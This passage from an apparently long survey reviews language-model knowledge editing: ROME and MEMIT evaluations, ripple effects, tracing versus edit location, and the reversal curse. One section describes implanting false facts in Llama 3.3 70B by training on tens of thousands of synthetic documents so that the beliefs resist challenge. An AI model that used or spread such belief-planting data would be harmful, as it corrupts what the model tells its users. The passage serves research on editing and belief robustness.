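| Other facts about the subject | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Averages over all six tests, including the easy one on aliases, ranged from 38% to 66% across models. Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says two-step questions are hardest and that scores fall further with more steps, while *ChainEdit* (2025) says logical consequences are hardest. The table suggests that the hardest type depends on the editing method.

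Popular subjects were especially difficult. After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. In at least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a wrong answer other than the old one, produced unrelated text or declined to answer.

The best method Cohen and colleagues tested was to put the new fact in the prompt before the questions, in the form "Imagine that Rome would have been the capital of Canada", and leave the weights unchanged. This beat ROME by 29 points on average in LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into their weights.

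### Consequences that nobody can specify

Testing the consequences of an edit requires knowing the correct answers, and a false fact may not determine them. If Canada's capital is Rome, perhaps Canada governs part of Italy and the Tiber flows through its capital, or perhaps the capital is a town in Ontario called Rome and the Tiber does not. Rome might also be the capital of both countries, in which case a model that still completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" is correct.

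*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) traces this difficulty to the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. For example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but often no world is clearly the most similar. If an edit makes the moon out of cheese, the consequences are hard even to list, and it is unclear, for instance, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

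Two further problems apply even to realistic edits. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can consider who said it and why, whereas an editing method receives only the sentence. Also, what a rational agent should conclude depends on its other beliefs, so an evaluator would have to know what else the model believes before calling its conclusion wrong.

Hase and colleagues therefore built a small artificial setting in which the correct answers after an edit can be calculated. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that a rational agent would assign to every related statement after learning a new fact. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. The recent facts in RippleEdits avoid part of the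 problem because they are true, so one can look up what follows from them.

### Damage to other facts

The last row of the RippleEdits table shows whether a model still recalls other facts about the edited subject, such as Canada's official languages. Cohen and colleagues asked only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so an edit without side effects would score 100%. ROME scored 37.6% in GPT-2 XL and, for popular subjects in LLaMA, 20.6%. CounterFact's neighborhood score does not measure this damage because it covers other subjects, and ROME's penalty against essence drift evidently does not prevent it.

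In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues looked inside a model to find out why editing one fact can damage its other abilities. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different order. Relations such as "two places clockwise in ring one" connect each entity to its neighbors. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks through these facts learned to represent the entities as rings in its hidden states. When the researchers used ROME to give an entity a new neighbor, the rings became distorted and sometimes fell apart, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and at reasoning. The distortion grew with the distance between the old neighbor and the new one.

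They found similar effects in Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week, which these models also represent as a ring. By this measure, changing the day after Monday from Tuesday to Wednesday is a smaller edit than changing it to Friday. Some distortion is unavoidable in such a test, because giving one entity a new neighbor while keeping all other facts the same breaks the ring, and no simple representation would fit the edited facts. Facts about capitals constrain one another less, so editing them may do less damage.

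Damage also accumulates over a long series of edits. The edits become less reliable, and their portability declines too. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compared ten methods on long series of edits and found that only WISE, which stores edits in an added memory, showed any portability, with a score of about 10.

### Letting the model answer freely

Most of these scores come from tests that help the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly and used six methods to insert the right answers one at a time. When the model then answered as it would for a user, it was right 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

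They compared the two procedures step by step and found four differences:

1. The usual test repeats the prompt used for the edit, with no instructions around it.
2. It uses teacher forcing, the name for supplying the correct earlier tokens, so one mistake can't lead to another.
3. It cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer.
4. It gives credit for individual matching tokens, even if the whole answer is wrong.

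The cutoff mattered most for ROME. When Llama-3-8B generated its own answers to the bare questions, a second language model judged 95.4% of them correct if they were cut at the right length, but only 47.8% if they ran until the model stopped on its own. One edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over. The edits had some effect on these models, but a user would not call the answers correct.

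Scores also varied widely around the average of 38.5%. ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%, while GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, lowered the average with a score of 1.2%.

After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, models gave the new answer about 9% of the time on average across all methods. The rate was 40.5% for fine-tuning and 0.1% for ROME. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged, but its rate was only about 2%.

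### Do MLP layers store knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude from the failed synonym and inverse tests that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns make certain words more likely after certain others. People can often describe them in linguistic terms, but the patterns do not correspond to facts or rules of grammar.

Part of their evidence is that the method for finding knowledge neurons works equally well for grammar. They applied the attribution search of Dai and colleagues to BERT, using 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which the word before the noun must agree with it in number. The search found the same neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. It found another neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither neuron appeared for the opposite number. Both were in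 the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, so the search gives no evidence that facts are stored separately.

The neurons also followed the grammatical rule only approximately. Suppressing the plural neuron made "two" and "several" less likely, although neither word had been part of the search. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes a plural noun without requiring one ("scattered rioting" is correct English). The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together.

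Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical prompts in GPT-2 XL. The two sites that Meng and colleagues had found, in the middle MLP layers and in late attention, were no longer distinct, and many traces of factual prompts also lacked them. This evidence is weaker, because the traced word in Niu and colleagues' agreement example had a probability of less than 0.01%, which left little to restore. Some of the factual prompts may also have been guesses, and Saynova and colleagues found no early site for guesses.

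One reply is that the argument assumes a demanding idea of knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a known fact to hold under every synonym and in both directions, but a person can know that dentists treat toothaches without knowing the word "odontalgia". Nishi and colleagues define knowledge more modestly, as a set of linked facts that a model can recall and combine. Chen and colleagues also criticize the idea of knowledge neurons, but say only that assigning each fact to a fixed few neurons may be too rigid.

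Another problem with the argument is that the toothache example doesn't show that the MLP layers had no part in storing the original fact. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for "toothache", "tooth pain" and "odontalgia" alike. It failed the synonym test only after ROME had changed one of the three answers, so the test shows only that ROME did not store the new fact in the way the model had stored the old one. Niu and colleagues have better support for their claims that changing MLP weights alone is not enough and that researchers need to study attention and the MLP layers together.

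### Training on documents instead

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, treat belief as a matter of degree. An implanted fact is deep to the extent that a model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time:

- Prompting: they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the best.
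- Weight editing: they split each fact into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- Training on documents: a language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the fact for granted, and they trained the model on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested several false facts, including that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the fact, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

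Training on invented documents was the only method that produced beliefs that survived pressure. Models trained this way argued back and cited details from the documents. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often gave it up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test and often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. Giving a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to think critically made no consistent difference.

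Facts that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could still identify it as false in a text. There was a similar limit in the hidden states, where a probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible, such as invented recent events.

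The comparison is not quite even, because AlphaEdit is built for short statements with one subject and one object, while the documents were based on a description several paragraphs long that included supporting evidence and likely implications. Some of what looks like reasoning from the new fact may be recall of those texts. However, the description also provides a standard for judging the model's answers, because it specifies which of the many possible worlds those answers should reflect. Training on diverse documents also generalized better than training on mere paraphrases of the description.

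Such training needs a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a special tag before each document. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated a new fact in the tag as its own knowledge on 86% of simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. But when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it abandoned the fact more often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

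As a side effect of the deeper belief, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking the models whether various things were real, including places and substances that the researchers had made up. The models' scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed. The model that took its facts from the tag kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones.

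## Testing whether a fact's location predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT should change, on the assumption that the best layer for editing a fact is the one where tracing finds it. This seems obvious, since correcting a card in a filing cabinet requires finding the right drawer first. Researchers also reason in reverse, taking a successful edit as a sign that they have found where the model stores the fact.

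Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where tracing effects are larger, that they work only there, or that an edit elsewhere would have been worse. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compares editing with tracing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared them only in averages over many facts.

### 652 facts and nine layers

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs, five neighboring layers at a time. For each layer they recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability the noise had removed. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's standard choice for this model, and layer 28 is the last.

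Their main measure of success is the rewrite score,

rewrite score = (P_after(o*) − P_before(o*)) / (1 − P_before(o*))

where o* is the new object. An edit that raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.51 has achieved 0.49 of a possible 0.98, so it scores 0.5.

If the inference is right, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts with large tracing effects at that layer. The correlation between edit success and tracing effect there was −0.13, so if anything, edits worked slightly worse where the effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues used Meng and colleagues' original measures, which do not rescale the probabilities, the correlation at layer 6 was −0.006.

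They also fitted regressions that predict the rewrite score from the edit layer, the tracing effect, or both:

| Predictor | Variance explained, R² (%) |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7 |
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Both | 94.8 |

R² is 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the overall average, and 100% if they are exact. The edit layer enters the regression as a category, so the prediction for an edit at layer 9 is the average score of all edits at layer 9. The tracing effect enters as a number, and the prediction follows a straight line. The combined regression fits a separate line for each layer, so tracing can improve its predictions only by explaining differences between facts edited at the same layer. This raises R² by 0.1 percentage points. The R² values of the separate regressions sum to more than 94.8% because tracing effects also vary from layer to layer, so the two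 predictors partly explain the same variation.

Predictions based on the layer were typically off by 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1, and predictions based on the tracing effect were off by 0.32. Hase and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind the choice of layers is false, although ROME works well at the layers Meng and colleagues chose.

### Little variance left to explain

The figure of 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because nearly all of it must come from the contrast between layer 28, the last layer, and the other eight. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers except layer 28, so the differences among those eight layers contribute almost nothing to the variance. The reported errors imply that edits at layer 28 almost always failed. This is expected, because ROME makes its change at the subject's name, and no later attention can carry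 it to the end of the prompt.

No predictor could have added much for the remaining layers. Edits at layer 6 average 99%, so scores can vary little between facts, and small irregularities can determine the correlation. The correlation of −0.13 is therefore poor evidence that tracing actively misleads an editor.

The high scores are still evidence against the inference. If edits worked only where a model stores a fact, they should have failed at layers where the fact's trace was flat, but they succeeded at almost every layer. However, ROME's rewrite scores cannot show whether location helps when an edit is difficult.

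Hase and colleagues also used a harder test, measuring how well ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts. The edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in this score, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. For the neighborhood score, the layer explained 1.1% and tracing added half a point. Even these small gains don't necessarily support the inference that edits work best where tracing locates a fact, because a negative relationship would also increase the variance explained. For the average of the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

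### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Inserting a false fact may also be the wrong test. An editor who wants to add something may not need to know where the old fact is, whereas one who wants to remove or strengthen the old fact presumably does. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other editing problems, which resemble causal tracing more closely. For the statement that the Autonomous University of Madrid is located in Spain, they are as follows:

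- Tracing reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when noise covered the university's name.
- Fact erasure makes "Spain" as improbable as possible.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" even more probable.
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" although noise covers the name.

They tried each problem with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The five-layer versions can change exactly the layers that a tracing window restores. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the edit layer explains, and the second is what the tracing effect adds to it:

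| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

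These results largely resolve the objection that ROME left no variance to explain. In several cells the layer accounts for less than half of the variance, and tracing still adds at most 1.5 points there. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, but tracing would add more than this if a fact's location mattered much.

The largest addition, 3.2 points for forcing, is about 9% of what the layer left unexplained. It is statistically significant, and the relationship is positive, as the inference predicts. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noised input, because the other problems share forcing's remaining features but show no such relationship. The one success therefore has little practical use, since there is no need for a model to answer questions about a subject whose name is unreadable. Even for forcing, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using the traces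 to choose one.

The conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues changed the method. They repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, questions from zsRE, ten-layer tracing windows, effects at the last subject token only, and a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They also looked separately at the 74 facts whose effects were confined to a few layers. Tracing should have succeeded for these if it failed only because most facts are spread across every layer, but with ROME it added only 0.2 points. However, all the experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights, so the relationship could differ in much larger models.

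### Why averages can agree when single facts do not

Meng and colleagues had found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best at about the layer where the average tracing effect peaked. That finding and the near-zero correlations are compatible, as a small example with invented numbers shows:

| | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
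| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rewrite score, each fact | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Tracing does not identify the best layer to edit for every fact, even though the average tracing effect and average edit score are both highest at layer 15 and lowest at layer 25. Fact A has its largest tracing effect at layer 5, but editing it there gives a score of 0.7 instead of 0.9. At layer 25, only fact C has any tracing effect, yet edits to A and B work just as well. Tracing effects and scores correlate positively across all nine combinations of fact and layer because both depend on the layer. The regressions therefore have to control for layer before any difference in scores can be attributed to tracing.

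Something similar happens in GPT-J. Edits at layer 6 work for facts in general, even though many of the 652 facts have their largest tracing effect well before or after that layer.

The best layer for editing facts in general also depends on what the editor measures. Hase and colleagues also tested for essence drift by having the original model write short descriptions of each subject and checking how much worse the edited model predicted them. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this test, while editing earlier layers gave better results on the other measures. When they included essence drift in the overall score, the differences between layers shrank and the best layers were closer to the middle of the network.

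### How an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions, so a successful edit may not confirm the result of a trace.

Their more specific hypothesis is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers supply. If several layers together give "Seattle" a 4-point lead over "Paris" in the final word scores, a change that adds 10 points to "Paris" will reverse the order, whichever layers supplied the lead. ROME is well suited to finding such a change because it keeps adjusting the new value until "Paris" scores higher. A high rewrite score therefore shows what a layer can contribute after an edit, which may be largely unrelated to what it contributed before.

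Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation, that an edit works by changing a step the model needs to reach its answer, whether or not the fact is stored there. Several layers usually have to process a subject before the model can answer. For most facts, a second path also worked, so no single set of layers was essential.

Their experiments replaced hidden states rather than editing weights, so this remains a proposal. One could test it by editing the same fact at layers on and off its path. The results from GPT-J suggest that necessary steps cannot fully explain where edits work. ROME worked at layer 25 of 28, while in the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied, the subject usually needed no further processing after the first quarter of the layers. An edit that late probably adds its own answer to a finished representation, as the override hypothesis predicts.

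### Optimal edits at random places

If an edit can override the rest of the model, its success at a chosen location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there until we know how well an equally good edit would work elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness, a general behavior rather than a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

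Wang and Veitch began by repeating an earlier experiment. A probe is trained on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and the 16 heads with the most accurate probes are treated as the location of truthfulness. The intervention adds a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads. The vector points from the average false answer toward the average truthful one. Wang and Veitch compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size. Intervening on the heads chosen by probing did far better on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness, while intervening on the random sets often had no noticeable effect. This result would usually count as strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

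The comparison had a weakness, though. The same activations determined both which heads to edit and which vector to add, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers to false ones, but allowed the training to change the hidden state only by

⟨a, o⟩ W b

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W is the matrix that feeds them into the hidden state, and a and b are vectors to be learned. The product ⟨a, o⟩ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit for each input, and W b is the direction of the change. To confine the edit to certain heads, they kept the entries of b for all other heads at zero.

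The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 heads chosen by probing as the same kind of training applied to every head in the model. It often worked just as well at random sets of 16 heads. When single heads were edited instead, five of 24 picked at random matched the fully trained model, and none of the five had a high probing accuracy. If editing any one of five unrelated heads can control a behavior almost perfectly, a successful edit to one of them can't show that the model represents the behavior there.

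Part of this flexibility comes from the form of the edit. The restriction applies only to b, which determines where the edit writes. Because a can still draw on every head in the layer, an edit to a single head may use information from the others. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that a model might pick up from many places, while a single fact could be confined to fewer. The heads chosen by probing still had a small advantage on one multiple-choice test, which compares the probabilities of given answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may relate more to what the model knows than to what it writes, but they do not regard the result as rigorous evidence.

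### Directions that normally do nothing

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows in detail how an intervention can succeed through a part of the network that is normally inactive. It studies a finer version of activation patching that copies only the component of a state along one chosen direction from one run into another.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

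y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals x, and the third unit alone produces it. The first unit contains the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with x = 1 and copies from a run with x = 5 only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with x = 5, although neither of these units contributes to the output in a normal run. The first unit varies with the input, and the patch transfers some of that variation to the second, which affects the output. The result is therefore the same as if the researcher had found the direction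 in which the network represents its input.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, including for factual recall, and connected them mathematically to rank-one edits like ROME's. An edit can use a pattern that only identifies the subject to switch on a direction that the model does not otherwise use for the fact. This gives the override hypothesis a concrete mechanism and explains how an edit can work at a layer that plays no part in normal recall. Makelov and colleagues also give an example where patching along a single direction finds one that the model does use, and they do not reject the method altogether. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the intervention.

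### Choosing neurons instead of layers

Tracing may have failed to guide editing because whole layers are too coarse a unit. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, take this view and select individual MLP neurons. Their method, FiNE, gives each neuron a score for the old answer:

score = (the neuron's activation at the last token) × (how much its output raises the answer word)

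It picks the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of the answer, leaving out the last three layers, where changes tend to make the model's text repetitive. It then trains a vector to add to each neuron's output weights so that the model gives the new answer.

To test whether the selection matters, Pan and colleagues applied the same training to randomly chosen neurons. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer to the edited prompt and to prompts with another name for the subject, and how often they kept their answers about the subject's other attributes:

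| Model | Neurons | Edited prompt (%) | Other name (%) | Other attributes kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J | Random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

In all three models, edits to the selected neurons carried over better to another name for the subject, by 11 to 30 percentage points. This is the clearest experimental support for choosing an edit's location carefully. By contrast, when Pan and colleagues removed the localization step from ROME, its success on the edited prompt fell by only two or three points, and it preserved more of the subject's other attributes.

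The table also suggests that FiNE preserves a subject's other attributes better than ROME mostly because it changes a few neurons instead of a whole matrix, and that the location of those neurons matters little. ROME kept the other attributes in only 37–49% of cases. After a ROME edit that made the actress Jean Smart a cello teacher, the model placed her birth in the Czech Republic, while the model edited with FiNE still gave Seattle. But editing randomly chosen neurons preserved other attributes almost as well as editing the selected ones, and slightly better in GPT-J.

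Even the better results with other names do not show that FiNE finds the fact. A change to a neuron's output weights affects the output only in proportion to the neuron's activation. Random neurons are mostly inactive for a given prompt, so editing them has little effect, and editing any set of strongly active neurons might work better. The score also depends on the answer word. For the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the top neurons in GPT-J promote words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India", and they would presumably do the same for many other people from India. A fairer control would be to edit Hegde's citizenship through neurons selected for someone else from the same country. If that worked equally well, FiNE would have found where the model produces the word "India" for many different facts.

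The choice of layer again made little difference to success on the edited prompt. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama 2, it succeeded at least 99% of the time at each of the five layers they tried, from layer 5 to layer 25. Without this restriction, most of the neurons FiNE selected were in higher layers than the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. The two localization methods pick different parts of the network, but both lead to edits that work on the edited prompt.

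Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, provide indirect evidence on whether a fact's location matters. Their method uses gradients to find the weights that contribute most to a set of facts and trains only those, about 1% of the model. Edits succeeded in many layers, in both MLP and attention modules, although the MLP edits carried over better to related questions. When they used only 200 facts to locate the weights, about a quarter of the dataset, they edited the whole dataset about as successfully as when they used every fact, and with less damage to unrelated knowledge.

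Li and colleagues infer that a model stores similar facts in similar places. But they would get the same result if certain weights suited this kind of edit regardless of the fact. In either case, the editor did not need to locate the other three quarters of the facts.

### Layers that suit all facts

Other researchers choose a location once for a whole model. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) add one new neuron to an MLP and generate its weights afresh for each question about an edited fact. The result depended strongly on which layer received the neuron, so they first searched for suitable layers in each model and then used those for every fact. The regressions of Hase and colleagues would lead us to expect that the same layers suit all facts in a model.

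Friedman and Song repeated the original steps on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They traced facts and ran the severing test, in which the gap between MLPs and attention was largest in layers 3–10. They also used MEMIT to insert the same 1,000 CounterFact facts into each of eight bands of layers, and settled on layers 3–10 for all their edits.

Friedman and Song tested each band on the same facts, so their comparison is a fair way to choose layers for MEMIT. It also shows that average traces can still suggest a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar model. It cannot show that a fact benefits from an edit at its own location, because they edited all the facts in the same band each time. To test that, they would have had to edit each fact in the band where its own trace was strongest and compare the results with those from editing every fact in layers 3–10. Their listed limitations include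 the finding that tracing does not reliably identify the best layer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes a better case for using knowledge of the mechanism. Researchers can choose what to edit by finding the components with the largest effect on the output, or by working out the stages of recall and selecting the components that perform one of them. Guo and colleagues took the second approach and selected the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes. Training only these layers produced edits that held up better when the question's format changed, and caused fewer side effects, than training components selected for their effect on the output did. They found this with facts about athletes' sports and with CounterFact, in several models.

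The experiment suggests that location may affect how thorough an edit is, even if testing only the edited prompt shows no difference. It does not support the original inference, though, because Guo and colleagues looked for a stage that many facts pass through rather than choosing a layer for each fact. Knowing where lookup generally happens could help a researcher even if they can't tell from a single trace where a particular fact is.

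### Removing a fact

Where a fact is stored should matter more for deleting it than for replacing it. A new fact only has to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one is stored, but a fact someone wants to delete, such as a private address, may remain in the model unless the editor changes the weights that store it.

The erasure experiment used the 489 facts to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 2%. The tracing effect added at most 0.3 points to what the layer explained, which is strong evidence that tracing does not help to suppress an answer. The evidence about deletion is weaker, because Hase and colleagues measured how far the probability of the answer fell. An edit can lower the probability of "Spain" by adding a vector that counteracts it, without changing the stored fact. The second paths that Hochman and colleagues found are another reason for caution, because a model that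 can no longer retrieve a fact in the usual way may still be able to retrieve it in another.

One way to look for such remnants is to retrain the model on some of the removed information and see how easily the rest returns. Guo and colleagues tried this and found the facts harder to recover when they had removed them by training the lookup components than when they had trained components selected for their effect on the output. A test of the original prompt would have missed this effect of location.

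*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more skeptical conclusion about methods that identify the weights responsible for some knowledge and then change only those weights to remove it. Lee and colleagues used controlled experiments to test whether the restriction itself helps remove the knowledge. They found that no fixed set of weights has to change for a model to unlearn something, which contradicts the assumption behind these methods.

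The two results conflict less than they seem to. Edits to many different sets of weights may be able to suppress a fact, but some stages of the computation may still be better places to edit because suppression there is harder to reverse. If so, someone who has to delete a person's address from a model would learn more from trying to recover it by retraining than from tracing where it appeared before the edit.

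## Testing recall in the reverse direction

Nearly all the tests so far give a model the subject of a fact and ask for the object. A person who knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle can also name it when asked for a famous tower in Seattle. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a left-to-right language model trained on "A is B" generally cannot supply A when asked about B. They called this failure the reversal curse.

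### Invented facts in a fixed order

Training texts often state real facts in both orders, so Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, which they paired at random. They made three sets of 30 facts:

- Name-first facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- Description-first facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
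- Facts that appear in both orders, in separate documents.

They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it was allowed, which gave 3,600 short documents. The facts in both orders served only as training material, from which a model could learn that such statements are reversible. After training GPT-3 on all the documents, Berglund and colleagues asked about the other two sets in new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, scored as follows:

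| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% accuracy is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. That difficulty can't explain the 0.0% accuracy, because in that test the model only had to produce a name. Picking one of the 30 names at random would be right 3.3% of the time.

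Accuracy could miss weak recall of the fact, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In 11 of the runs, the right name was slightly less probable than the random one.

This comparison matters because a wrong answer alone doesn't prove that a model has failed to draw the inference. Language models predict what people would write, which need not include everything that follows from the training text. Yet people do state facts in both orders, so training on "A is B" should raise the probability a model assigns to "B is A" at least a little, but it did not do so in GPT-3.

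Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect by varying the training settings, using Llama instead of GPT-3, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, and training a prompt instead of the model's weights, but the models still failed to recall facts in reverse. They also trained Llama models on instructions for answering certain questions. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question was named before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first ("Answer with this when you see that question").

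The models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, even though they could not reverse one learned in training. Given the statement in one order and three worked examples, every size of GPT-3, including the smallest with 350 million weights, reversed at least 96.7% of the facts.

### Celebrities and their parents

To test whether the problem affects real knowledge, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDB. It answered correctly 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and it gave the right name at least once for 33% of the pairs. (A figure caption puts the score at 28%, which may be the average over single answers.) For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

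This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Texts about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few texts start with her and then name him, so GPT-4 could plausibly fail the reverse question because it saw few statements in that order. But the reverse question also gives a less familiar name, and a model may recall less about an obscure name in any order. The selection of pairs also exaggerates the gap, because the reverse test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had answered the forward question correctly. If Berglund and colleagues had started with parents whose children GPT-4 could name, the gap would probably have been smaller.

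GPT-4's later training may also have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama models that had received no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Song lyrics provide an example without obscure names. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about the US national anthem. GPT-4 correctly gave the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but when given that next line and asked which line comes before it, it answered incorrectly.

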